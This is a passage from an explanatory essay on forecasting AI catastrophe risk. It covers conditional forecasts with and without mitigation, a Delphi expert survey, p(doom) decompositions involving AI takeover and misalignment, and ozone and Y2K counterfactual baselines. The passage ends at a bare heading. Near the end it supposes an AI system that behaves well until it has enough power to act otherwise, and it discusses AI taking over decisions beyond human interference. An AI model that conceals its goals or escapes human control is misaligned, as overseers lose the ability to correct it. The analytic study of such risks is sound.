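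The trial is a rare check on this kind of expert judgement. Experts expected a sizeable benefit from AI, but the trial found none. The earlier panel had made the opposite error, underestimating how soon AI would match virologists on the written test. Experts could be just as wrong about safeguards, in either direction. Pairs of forecasts show only how much people believe a safeguard would help. The trial couldn't test whether safeguards work, because it had no group using fully protected models to compare with the group whose models had lost some of their protections.

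### Business as usual and pragmatic mitigations

Saeri and colleagues covered far more risks but described the safeguards much less precisely. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and the team published the results in June 2026. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. As few as 34 claimed expertise in a given risk (environmental harm), compared with 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions.

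For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. They did this for two scenarios:

- Under *Business as Usual*, organisations and governments "continue their existing practices but do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations".
- Under *Pragmatic Mitigations*, they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

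Like Ord's version from 2020, Business as Usual includes existing mitigation, in this case that of late 2025.

The second scenario doesn't name any safeguards. The team kept the description short because it feared that details, such as a percentage of GDP to spend, would influence the answers without meaning much even to specialists. In pilot tests, experts took the wording to mean realistic measures for the near future. But one expert could still have imagined compulsory safety tests and another only voluntary guidelines, and the team accepts that this makes the comparison less exact.

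The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for seven of the risks. The figures come from the study, except the 17% for environmental harm under Business as Usual, which comes from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether through misuse, accident or an AI system's own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems to get ahead. "Misalignment" means AI systems act against human goals or values.

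| Risk | Business as Usual | Pragmatic Mitigations | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 9 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 7 |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 8 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 |
| False information | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | 3 to 8 |

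Under Business as Usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under Pragmatic Mitigations, only five did. These were the four with 11% or 12% in the table and the risk of inequality and unemployment, also at 11%. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

The drop from 18 risks to five makes the change in the underlying estimates look larger than it is, because a risk that went from 11% to 9% would drop out of the count. The team used 10% only as a reference level for comparing risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* adds that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. On the five-point severity scale, the average rating fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk.

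The percentages for different risks can't be added together because many of the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe of any kind.

Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons why the largest risks also tended to fall the most. Experts may consider them easier to reduce, people may already be working on them, or a high estimate may simply have more room to fall. The last reason cannot be the full explanation, because competitive dynamics and environmental harm began at almost the same level, yet mitigation cut the first by more than half and the second by less than a third. But there were few experts on environmental harm, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

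The experts' comments suggest why they thought so much risk would remain. One called power centralisation "stubbornly persistent", because the organisations developing AI are often best placed to profit from it. Another doubted that any technical fix could make dangerous capabilities predictable, since they emerge as developers build larger systems. One expert expected pragmatic measures to reduce misalignment risk only "by a relatively small amount".

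The estimates are also high for reasons unrelated to mitigation. The study reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the epidemic studies report medians. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and each expert answered only about their own speciality, where they may be even more worried. The team acknowledges that the experts had no record of accurate forecasting, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

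Above all, the study sets a low threshold for a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, whereas the 2022 tournament required about 800 million. A financial loss of $100 billion would also qualify, though LEAP counted that only as a smaller warning event. So would a non-physical harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The Delphi team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because some of the harms on its list already cost more than that each year.

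An expert could therefore consistently give a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 in the Delphi study and a 0.3% chance in LEAP. They would think that AI might cause a very expensive disaster in the next few years but is very unlikely to kill hundreds of millions of people.

### Why neither study gives a no-mitigation risk of extinction

The Delphi study's highest level of harm runs from just over a million deaths to an existential threat to humanity. The answers don't show whether an expert who gave that level 20% put nearly all of it on a financial crash or a large epidemic, or reserved half of it for extinction. The epidemic studies used an even lower threshold of 100,000 deaths.

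The effect of safeguards in the epidemic study is a poor guide to their effect on the risk of AI-caused extinction. The median expert in that study put the risk of an epidemic at 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with them, about a threefold difference. Multiplying the tournament experts' 3% chance of AI-caused extinction by three would give about 9%, but the two dangers call for different defences. Checks on mail-order DNA may stop an amateur, but they would do less against a government with its own laboratories, and nothing against an AI system that did not need a virus. The tournament experts also did not say that they were counting on the safeguards in the epidemic study, so there is no particular reason to remove the effect of those safeguards from their forecasts.

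Both studies also measured the effect of adding safeguards to existing ones, such as the companies' safety teams or the police. No participant had to imagine a world without the existing safeguards. Even for epidemics, the 0.85 points are the difference between two conditional forecasts, and a world whose governments require screening may also be safer for other reasons.

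## How can a low forecast go with a high value of mitigation?

A forecaster can estimate the probability of catastrophe with certain safeguards, the probability without them, and how likely people are to adopt them, then combine these into an unconditional forecast. Someone can therefore put the risk of an AI catastrophe below 1% and still expect it to rise steeply if people dropped the safeguards.

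Call the catastrophe D, the mitigation M, and the probability that people carry out the mitigation q. The probability that they carry it out and a catastrophe happens anyway is q × P(D|M), where P(D|M) means the probability of D given M. The probability that they don't carry it out and a catastrophe happens is (1 − q) × P(D|not M). Every catastrophe falls into exactly one of these cases, so the forecast is their sum:

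P(D) = q × P(D|M) + (1 − q) × P(D|not M)

This is the law of total probability. P(D) is the unconditional forecast, and P(D|not M) is the no-mitigation risk for whatever efforts M includes.

M stands for adequate mitigation, but a forecaster has to define it by what people do. It might mean that every leading developer tests its models to a stated standard and withholds any that fail. If "adequate" meant only "good enough to prevent a catastrophe", P(D|M) would be zero by definition. Different definitions change the parts of the formula without changing the total. In the asteroid story, the forecast is 1% whether M means that the agencies launch the spacecraft or that the spacecraft works. Under the first definition, q is 100% and P(D|M) is 1%. Under the second, q is 99%, P(D|M) is zero and P(D|not M) is 100%.

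The calculations here treat the conditional probabilities as causal effects, so P(D|not M) is the risk the world would face if people dropped the mitigation. Conditional forecasts don't always mean this, and when they don't, the calculated limits may not hold.

### Two forecasters who both say 0.59%

Suppose Alice and Bob both see a 95% chance of adequate mitigation. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% with the mitigation and 8% without it. Bob puts it at 0.58% with the mitigation and 0.78% without it.

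Alice expects 9,500 of 10,000 possible futures to have adequate mitigation, and 19 of those to end in catastrophe. She expects another 40 catastrophes among the remaining 500. Bob expects about 55 catastrophes in futures with adequate mitigation and about four in futures without it. Both expect 59 catastrophes in total, so both forecast a 0.59% chance of catastrophe.

Yet Alice thinks the mitigation lowers the risk by 7.8 percentage points, while Bob thinks it lowers it by only 0.2. A reader could not work out this difference from their forecasts alone. About two-thirds of the catastrophes Alice expects come from the 5% of futures without the mitigation, so her main worry is that people will fail to adopt it. Bob mostly fears a catastrophe that the mitigation would not prevent.

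Suppose a campaign raises the chance of adequate mitigation from 95% to 96%. Alice's forecast falls from 0.59% to 0.512%, a reduction of about 1 in 1,280. Bob's falls to 0.588%, a reduction of 1 in 50,000. If the catastrophe would kill 800 million people, roughly the threshold in the 2022 tournament, the campaign saves about 620,000 lives in expectation by Alice's figures and 16,000 by Bob's. The effect of any such campaign is the rise in q multiplied by the gap between the two conditional risks, a calculation that doesn't use the forecast itself.

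People can also make different forecasts while agreeing about how dangerous AI is and how well a mitigation works. Suppose Carol accepts both of Alice's conditional estimates but gives the mitigation only a 50% chance of happening. Her forecast is then 4.1%, about seven times Alice's. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) similarly says that published estimates of extinction risk may differ because they rest on different assumptions about safeguards and institutions. It suggests asking which assumptions matter, and which interventions would work under a range of plausible conditions.

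### Doing more and doing less

Mitigation beyond what Alice and Bob expect can lower the risk by at most P(D), which is 0.59 percentage points for both forecasters, because the risk can't fall below zero. If people abandon the expected mitigation, the risk rises from P(D) to P(D|not M), an increase of 7.41 points by Alice's figures and 0.19 by Bob's. A low forecast therefore limits the value of additional mitigation, but the value of the mitigation already expected depends on the risk without it.

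| Change in what people do | Effect on Alice's forecast | Effect on Bob's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| They become certain to carry out the mitigation | Falls by 0.39 points | Falls by 0.01 points |
| They also improve it until it never fails | Falls by 0.59 points in all | Falls by 0.59 points in all |
| They abandon it | Rises by 7.41 points | Rises by 0.19 points |

The table also suggests where Alice and Bob would put extra work. Alice would first try to make sure that people carry out the mitigation. Bob would look for better mitigation, because making sure they carry out the current kind would hardly help.

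Suppose M is a law, and Alice gives it a 95% chance of passing. A minister reads her forecast of 0.59% and decides that so small a risk doesn't justify the law. The minister has mistaken her forecast for the risk without the law, which Alice puts at 8%. Her forecast is low partly because she expects the minister to pass the law. If enough officials made the same mistake to cut the law's chance of passing to 50%, her forecast would rise to 4.1%. Bob's would rise only to 0.68%, so the mistake would do little harm if Bob were right.

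A donor considering a research project that neither forecaster expects is in a different position from the minister, because the project can remove at most 0.59 points of risk, however high the risk would be without mitigation. A company deciding whether to disband its safety team is like the minister, since forecasters already count on the team's work.

If the risk without mitigation is more than twice the forecast, abandoning the expected work would raise the risk by more than any extra work could lower it. For Alice, the risk without mitigation is almost 14 times the forecast. In Shah's revised estimates it is less than twice the forecast, at roughly 15% without longtermists' work and roughly 9% with it.

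### How much danger a low forecast allows

The forecast also limits how high the no-mitigation risk can be. The part of the forecast that comes from futures without the mitigation can't be larger than the whole:

(1 − q) × P(D|not M) ≤ P(D)

Dividing both sides by 1 − q gives

P(D|not M) ≤ P(D) / (1 − q)

For Alice and Bob, the limit is 0.59% divided by 5%, or 11.8%. Alice's 8% is fairly close to it, and Bob's 0.78% is far below it. The no-mitigation risk can reach the limit only if the mitigation never fails, because any risk that remains with the mitigation accounts for part of the forecast.

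The table applies the formula to the tournament's median forecasts of AI-caused extinction by 2100, treating each median as one person's view.

| Chance of adequate mitigation | Highest no-mitigation risk for a forecast of 0.38% (superforecasters) | Highest no-mitigation risk for a forecast of 3% (AI experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76% | 6% |
| 90% | 3.8% | 30% |
| 95% | 7.6% | 60% |
| 99% | 38% | No limit |

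Someone who forecasts 0.38% must therefore think either that AI would be fairly unlikely to cause extinction even without the mitigation, or that the mitigation is very likely to work. The tournament's participants gave reasons of both kinds.

Holding both views can require great confidence that adequate mitigation will happen. A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.38% and the no-mitigation risk at 20% must think adequate mitigation is at least 98.1% likely and would leave a risk of less than 0.4%. If the no-mitigation risk is 50%, the chance of adequate mitigation must be at least 99.2%. Anyone who cites the superforecasters' 0.38% and adds that the risk would be 50% without mitigation is attributing that much confidence to the superforecasters.

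A forecaster could be that confident without being as confident in any single defence. Suppose there are three defences, each with an 80% chance of working, and any one is enough. If they fail independently, all three fail only 0.8% of the time, so q is 99.2%. But defences against AI may well fail together. A race between companies could weaken testing, safety research and regulation all at once, which would make the chance of losing all three much higher than 0.8%.

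### Similar totals from different parts

The formula with M has only two cases. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the path to disaster into four steps, which makes it easier to see what kind of mitigation a forecast depends on. They consider *transformative AI*, meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people. The steps have these probabilities:

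- p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a given period.
- p₂ is the chance that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- p₃ is the chance that, if it takes over, its goals already conflict with human flourishing.
- p₄ is the chance that, if its goals are good at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change or new dangers appear.

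"Doom" here means extinction or permanent disempowerment, and there are two routes to it. The AI can be misaligned when it takes over, or it can start out aligned and go wrong later. Adding the probabilities of the two routes gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of these four probabilities, so they chose illustrative values that roughly reproduce well-known forecasts. They warn readers not to attribute the values to the people who made those forecasts. The table shows four of their scenarios with their original names. The last two columns apply their formula to two cases they don't calculate, one where any AI that takes over is misaligned and one where transformative AI is certain to take over if it arrives.

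| Scenario | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) | If misalignment is certain | If takeover is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 25% | 38% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 65% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 80% | 19% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.38% | 2% | 3.8% |

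The first three scenarios all put p(doom) between 15% and 20% but depend on different defences. In "Grok Will Know Better", AI will probably take over, and people are safe mainly because its goals are good. If alignment failed, the risk would rise from 15% to 80%. In "Machines of Loving Grace", people are safe mainly because AI usually doesn't take over. Losing that protection would raise the risk from 20% to 65%, while a complete failure of alignment would raise it only to 30%. A government that knew only the totals could not tell whether to worry more about AI systems' goals or about how much authority people give them.

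Growiec and Prettner also argue that scenarios with the same p(doom) aren't equivalent, because they lead to different economic growth and welfare. By their formula, the chance of "cornucopia", their term for an outcome in which a well-aligned AI takes over and the economy booms, is 6% in "Radically Agnostic", 10.5% in "Machines of Loving Grace" and 65% in "Grok Will Know Better".

"Nothing Ever Changes" matches the superforecasters' 0.38% with a weak hazard. Transformative AI probably doesn't arrive, and it rarely takes over if it does, so the risk would be only 2% even if misalignment were certain. Very different values can give the same total. Suppose transformative AI has a 95% chance of arriving and then an 80% chance of taking over, while p₃ and p₄ are each 0.25%. The total is again 0.38%, but the risk if alignment failed would be 76%.

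The risk without alignment research may be lower than that 76%. Someone might set p₃ at 0.25% because they think alignment is easy and would happen without much effort, or because they expect an enormous research programme to succeed. Without that research, the risk would be close to 0.38% in the first case and could approach 76% in the second. Even a forecast split into four parts doesn't show how much each part depends on mitigation.

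### How fast risk falls with spending

People can usually choose how much mitigation to undertake, and economists have a standard model for making that choice. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker introduced the model in 1972. They used the term *self-protection* for costly action that makes a loss less likely. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives burglar alarms and vaccination as examples.

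In the model, a person with wealth w might lose an amount L. Spending e on protection reduces the probability of the loss, p(e). The person chooses e to make expected utility as high as possible, where u(x) is how much they value having wealth x:

p(e) × u(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e)

If the best choice is to spend something, the amount satisfies this condition:

−p′(e) × [u(w − e) − u(w − e − L)] = p(e) × u′(w − e − L) + (1 − p(e)) × u′(w − e)

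Here p′(e) is the change in the probability per extra dollar, and u′ is the value of an extra dollar at a given level of wealth. The left side is the benefit of spending one more dollar on protection, which equals the resulting fall in probability multiplied by the utility at stake. Ehrlich and Becker, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, call this "the marginal gain from the reduction in p". The right side is the cost of that dollar, which the person gives up whether or not the loss happens.

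The level of risk, p(e), appears only on the cost side, as the chance that the person will be paying for protection out of wealth that the loss has reduced. For someone who values every dollar equally, the cost no longer depends on p(e), and the condition becomes −p′(e) × L = 1. This person keeps spending until the last dollar lowers the expected loss by one dollar, whether the remaining risk is 50% or 0.5%.

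A dollar spent on mitigation lowers the risk by the amount it raises the chance of adequate mitigation, multiplied by the gap between the risk without adequate mitigation and the risk with it. Alice and Bob have identical forecasts, but if a dollar raises that chance by the same amount for both, it lowers the risk 39 times as much by Alice's figures as by Bob's.

*The impact of health insurance on self-protection of Chinese rural residents* uses a version of the model that separates a person's "endowed" probability of falling ill from the actual probability after spending on prevention. Two villagers might both have a 1% chance of illness, one because of a strong constitution and the other because of expensive precautions. The second villager's low probability would be a poor reason to stop taking precautions, because it depends on them.

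An example in Peter's survey shows how little the level of risk can matter. A person with $200 has a 65% chance of losing $100 and can pay $30 to lower that chance to 35%. The payment reduces the expected loss by $30, which is what it costs. Paying $30 to cut the chance from 30% to zero would also reduce the expected loss by $30, so someone who values every dollar equally would be indifferent between paying and not paying in either case.

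People who dislike risk may prefer to cut the lower risk. If they pay $30 to remove a 30% chance of loss, they have $170 for certain instead of a gamble worth $170 on average, so all of them would accept. In Peter's original example, they might pay and still suffer the loss, which would leave them with $70 instead of $100. Peter shows that people who especially dislike making bad outcomes worse would refuse that payment.

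More generally, Peter reports, a more risk-averse person spends more on protection only if the probability of loss is below some threshold, which depends on the preferences of the people being compared. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives a threshold of one half for the simple case of quadratic utility. A forecast below 1% is far below that, so a dislike of risk would tend to strengthen the case for protection. But the model concerns one person who may lose money and knows how spending changes the odds. Extinction isn't a loss of money, and nobody knows how spending would change the odds of an AI catastrophe.

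The model also leaves out measures that make a loss smaller instead of less likely. Courbage and colleagues call these *self-insurance* and point out that good brakes do both, since they prevent some crashes and make others less severe. The right label for a measure against AI risk can depend on the outcome. Stockpiled food that kept survivors alive after a catastrophe would be self-insurance against the catastrophe but self-protection against extinction, because it would make extinction less likely.

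### When the level of risk matters

The level of risk still matters if it affects the benefit of further spending. Suppose that each million dollars of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, and that the risk without this work is 8%. The first million removes 0.8 percentage points. After $25 million the risk is about 0.57%, and the next million removes less than 0.06 points. In this case, a low forecast is good evidence that the next million will achieve little, but it is no reason to cancel the first $25 million.

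Gan (2026) models a case like this in more detail in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. An AI company divides its computing power between developing more capable models, safety research and serving customers. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The model covers the period in which AI progresses from automating coding to outperforming top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. At that speed, the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers.

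Gan assumes that the probability of this catastrophe at full speed is 75% in one version of the model and 25% in another, and uses both to see what extra safety research would do. The company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, especially early on, and customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise have received during the period. For the same loss to customers, the extra research cuts the risk by 24 percentage points in the first version, from 75% to 51%, and by 11 points in the second, from 25% to 14%.

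The difference arises because safety knowledge in Gan's model reduces the danger proportionally. In both versions, the programme roughly halves the *cumulative hazard*, the total of the monthly danger over the whole period, so it removes more percentage points when the danger starts higher. If the programme also halved the hazard when the starting risk was 1%, it would remove about half a percentage point. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed also tended to expect larger reductions for larger risks.

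Gan's results depend on the starting risk, not on a forecast that already allows for the programme. If a forecaster in the 25% version expected the company to carry out the programme, the forecast would be 14%, and cancelling the programme would raise the risk by 11 percentage points. The starting risks of 75% and 25% also reflect some mitigation, because the company already spends 5% of its computing power on safety.

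A high extinction risk can also reduce the incentive to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the danger of extinction makes people more impatient, because investments that pay off in the distant future are worth less when there may be nobody alive to benefit. Protection against extinction is one such investment. For example, if humanity had only a 50% chance of surviving other dangers over the next few centuries, preventing an AI catastrophe would secure a long future only half the time. If that chance were 95%, the same reduction in AI risk would be worth almost twice as much to later generations. Its value to people alive at the time of the catastrophe would change much less.

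## Can the risk without mitigation be known?

Alice's 8% describes a world without the mitigation, which nobody will see if people carry the mitigation out. Researchers faced the same difficulty with the loss of the ozone layer and with the millennium bug, a computer fault. They used chemistry to calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer without mitigation, and they studied the bug by looking at countries and firms that had made few repairs.

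### The ozone layer without the CFC ban

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet (UV) radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, governments largely ended their production. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which governments never regulated such gases and production grew by 3% a year. Their model linked chemistry, sunlight and air movement, so ozone loss changed temperatures and winds, which then affected the remaining ozone.

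By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero by 2058, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic ozone hole. Someone extending the earlier tropical trend would not have predicted this collapse. By 2060, summer levels of skin-burning radiation in the northern mid-latitudes had more than doubled.

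With the treaty, by contrast, scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Anyone who judged the danger of CFCs by that forecast would think them nearly harmless, because it already includes the treaty's effect.

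Egorova, Sedlacek and colleagues (2023), in *Montreal Protocol's impact on the ozone layer and climate*, repeated the exercise with a newer model that includes the oceans and sea ice. They simulated 1980 to 2100 three times with limits on the gases and three times without, and kept the other inputs the same. In the runs without limits, about 80% of the ozone was gone by the end of the century, which agrees well with the earlier studies.

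The effect on the climate is less certain. CFCs are also greenhouse gases, and Egorova and colleagues attribute up to 2.5°C of extra warming in 2100 to that alone. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* gives the same total for another simulation, but the match is partly a coincidence, because only 1.7°C of that warming comes from the gases' own greenhouse effect. The other 0.8°C arises because plants damaged by UV absorb less carbon dioxide. The underlying study, *The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink*, gives a range of 0.5 to 1°C for the warming from plant damage, because nobody knows exactly how much UV stunts plants.

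All three simulations also assume that people use about 3% more of the gases every year, whatever happens to the ozone. No model of the atmosphere can test that assumption. In the simulation by Egorova and colleagues, the growth begins in 1987 and multiplies the concentration of the regulated gases by about 28 by 2100. It is hard to believe that people would have kept increasing their use for decades while sunburn, skin cancer and crop damage got worse. Paul Young, who led the Lancaster study, said "we can hope that we never would have reached" such a world. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) quotes the official ozone assessment of 2022, which calls uncontrolled growth an "extreme scenario".

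The simulations can be used to answer a clear question, but not the question of what the treaty achieved. PMOD/WRC, the observatory in Davos where Egorova works, describes the baseline of an earlier simulation as a world "without any further national regulations, international agreements, or public actions" after 1987. This baseline excludes far more than one treaty, including national bans and even consumers' decisions to give up spray cans.

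Economists disagree about how much countries would have done to protect the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch) found that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each pursuing its own interest, and that national income explained much of the variation. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, Wagner (2009) objected that the emissions data were largely estimates used to fill gaps, and that they showed larger cuts than countries had reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that this dataset was the information policymakers had to act on at the time. But if the real cuts were smaller than the dataset showed, countries would have done less without the treaty.

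Chemists can therefore work out what a given amount of CFCs would do to the ozone layer. But how much people would have released depends on politics and markets, and on which mitigation efforts the baseline leaves out.

### The millennium bug without the repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In the late 1990s, governments and companies spent about $100 billion on checks and repairs in the United States alone. When the year 2000 (Y2K) arrived, very little went wrong. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never much to prevent.

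The best evidence that the repairs were needed comes from tests on machines that nobody had yet fixed. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) reports that Chrysler shut down an assembly plant in 1997 and set its clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have paid its workers. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that only 83 used dates and about three of those had faults. Even so, Kraft would have had to stop any production line with a faulty controller, because it could no longer be sure the food was safe. In the Gulf Times, Thomas adds that a fault would have prevented Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles from firing, and that a tenth of Visa's card machines could not handle cards expiring after 1999.

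Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work and so has an interest in the answer, but these faults were real. Chrysler in effect observed, on a small scale, what happens without mitigation. The test could not show how much damage would have followed, because people can work around some faults, for example by opening a jammed gate by hand.

The economist John Quiggin had doubted the warnings about Y2K since before 2000. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) points to places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Most Y2K campaigners considered those repairs inadequate. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries were not ready either. All of them had few problems. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have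 waited and repaired whatever broke, except in the few systems that had to run without interruption.

There were already signs of this in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year and their accounting software had to deal with the new date. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would happen in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was known to have failed in 1999, so by that ratio none would fail in 2000. The argument is not strong, because many of the most important systems had already been repaired by then.

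Defenders of the Y2K spending give several reasons why countries that did little to prepare also had few failures. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries, Russia and eastern Europe depended less on computers. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, made the same point to the journalist Barton when researchers at the firm IDC said the world had overspent. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) adds that outsiders had underestimated how many repairs these countries made in the last two months of 1999, and that multinational companies had fixed their own sites abroad. Some operators also switched to manual control for the night or kept extra staff on hand.

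Late starters could also use what others had learned. The UN-sponsored International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) compared national spending, adjusted for the number of automated systems. Its index ranged from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. But the price of repairing a line of code had fallen from $1–2 in 1996 to a few cents, so a country that started late could do the same work for much less.

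Quiggin finds the argument about dependence absurd for Italy, a rich country with many computers. He adds that less advanced countries should have suffered more, because they relied on the older machines and programs supposed to be most at risk. If Italy could save money by copying other countries' work, Australia could have done so too.

Quiggin's argument about extra spending is the stronger one. A rich country that did as little as Italy could expect to be fine. But others had already tested the equipment and found that serious faults occurred in only a few situations. Italy's experience is therefore good evidence of the risk when one country does little, but much weaker evidence of what the risk would have been if every country had done the same. The International Y2K Cooperation Center was proud of its work and sure that it had averted a crisis, but it still accepted that the full extent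 of the threat "will never be known".

The apparent danger from the Y2K bug fell partly because better information showed that some of it had never existed, as with the asteroid 2024 YR4. In late 1998, experts projected that 2% to 3% of the chips built into machinery would fail. Tests a year later found a rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate committee.

Quiggin also noticed that people who recommended repairs took little personal risk, because they could always credit the repairs if nothing went wrong, while those who recommended waiting would be blamed for any failure. The same could happen with AI, because decades without a catastrophe would look much the same whether safety work had succeeded or had never been needed.

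### Does AI have a no-mitigation baseline?

Ozone researchers had only one atmosphere to study, but they understood its chemistry. Y2K researchers could compare dozens of countries, though they had no such theory. Researchers studying a worldwide AI catastrophe have only one world to observe and no established theory of how the catastrophe would happen. More fundamentally, "AI without mitigation" might not describe anything.

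In a comment, a reader of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argued that the asteroid risk without mitigation can be found by ignoring human activity, but that without human activity there is no AI and so no AI risk. Forecasters therefore seem to imagine that AI becomes more capable while its safety does not improve. The reader called this "hopelessly unrealistic", since ordinary product work improves both.

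Climate change also comes from human activity, but the reader thought its baseline was reasonably clean. The owner of a coal plant gains nothing from emitting less carbon dioxide unless a law or tax changes that, so we can picture the same plant without climate policy. A chatbot company without any safety work is much harder to picture. The reader concluded that without a clean baseline, probabilities of AI catastrophe are surely useless for policy.

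This difficulty also arises outside AI. Companies had ordinary business reasons to fix their payroll software before 2000, and the Senate committee found that much of the Y2K spending came out of existing computer budgets. Some of it paid for new equipment that companies would have bought later anyway. Nobody can say exactly where routine maintenance ended and Y2K repair began, but it still made sense to ask what a particular repair had achieved. Climate policy also overlaps with things people do for other reasons, such as insulating their houses to save money.

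The objection is also much weaker for some dangers than for others. A company has a commercial reason to make AI do what its users want, but a safeguard that stops AI from helping a user make a dangerous virus makes the product worse for that user. Capability and safety are fairly easy to separate in this case, which is one reason the study of AI-assisted epidemics could specify its safeguards. The objection is stronger for AI systems that pursue goals of their own, because the methods that keep a system obedient also make it useful. Even then, commercial pressure only corrects faults that customers notice. Customers would not notice the fault in a system that behaved well until it had enough power to do otherwise, and a company that cared only about sales might not look for it.

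Forecasters can also avoid the problem by choosing a more modest baseline. Shah, for example, asked about a world with no additional action by longtermists. That condition removes one group of people and leaves everything else, so nobody has to decide which parts of product development count as safety. According to Shah, even Ord liked it. But the group's boundary is vague, and forecasters have to judge whether other people would take up some of the work if longtermists dropped it.

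Another option is to freeze effort at its present level, as Ord's business as usual and the Delphi study did. But effort can stay the same in more than one way. Suppose a company has 50 people testing two new models a year, and in five years it releases 20 models a year. If it freezes the number of testers, each model gets a tenth as much testing. If it freezes the amount of testing per model, it has to hire 450 more testers. Ord held resources constant, the Delphi study held practices constant, and Gan's model of an AI company started from a constant 5% share of computing power. These assumptions could lead to quite different risks.

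The cleanest comparison is between two fully described policies. For example, a government could require every developer to pass a certain test before releasing a model, or leave release decisions to the companies. A forecaster estimates the risk of catastrophe under each policy. Commercial incentives operate in both cases, so the forecaster doesn't have to imagine a world without them.

Regulators already work this way. In a cost-benefit analysis, the "no-action" baseline is the regulator's best estimate of what will happen without the proposed rule. In that baseline, existing laws still apply, companies still respond to their customers, and technology keeps changing. So a regulator considering a new rule on car brakes doesn't have to estimate how many people would die if cars had no brakes.

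Risk managers use two terms that seem closer to what critics of AI baselines have in mind. *Inherent risk* is the level of risk before an organisation applies its controls, and *residual risk* is the level after. For a warehouse, the residual risk of a serious fire might be 0.1% a year with sprinklers and alarms, and the inherent risk 2% without them. But the 2% assumes brick walls, staff who notice smoke and a nearby fire brigade, and nobody has a figure for a warehouse without any of these. Like the no-mitigation risk, inherent risk is only meaningful once someone specifies which controls to remove.

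Residual risk also differs slightly from a forecast, because it assumes that the controls are in place. Alice's residual risk is 0.2%, but her forecast is higher because people may not carry out the mitigation.

Naming two policies to compare makes the question answerable in principle, but it doesn't give a single figure for how dangerous AI would be if nobody did anything. This matters little, because no government or company will ever have to decide whether anyone does anything at all, whereas they often have to decide whether to keep, drop or add a particular measure.

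### Why a conditional forecast can mislead

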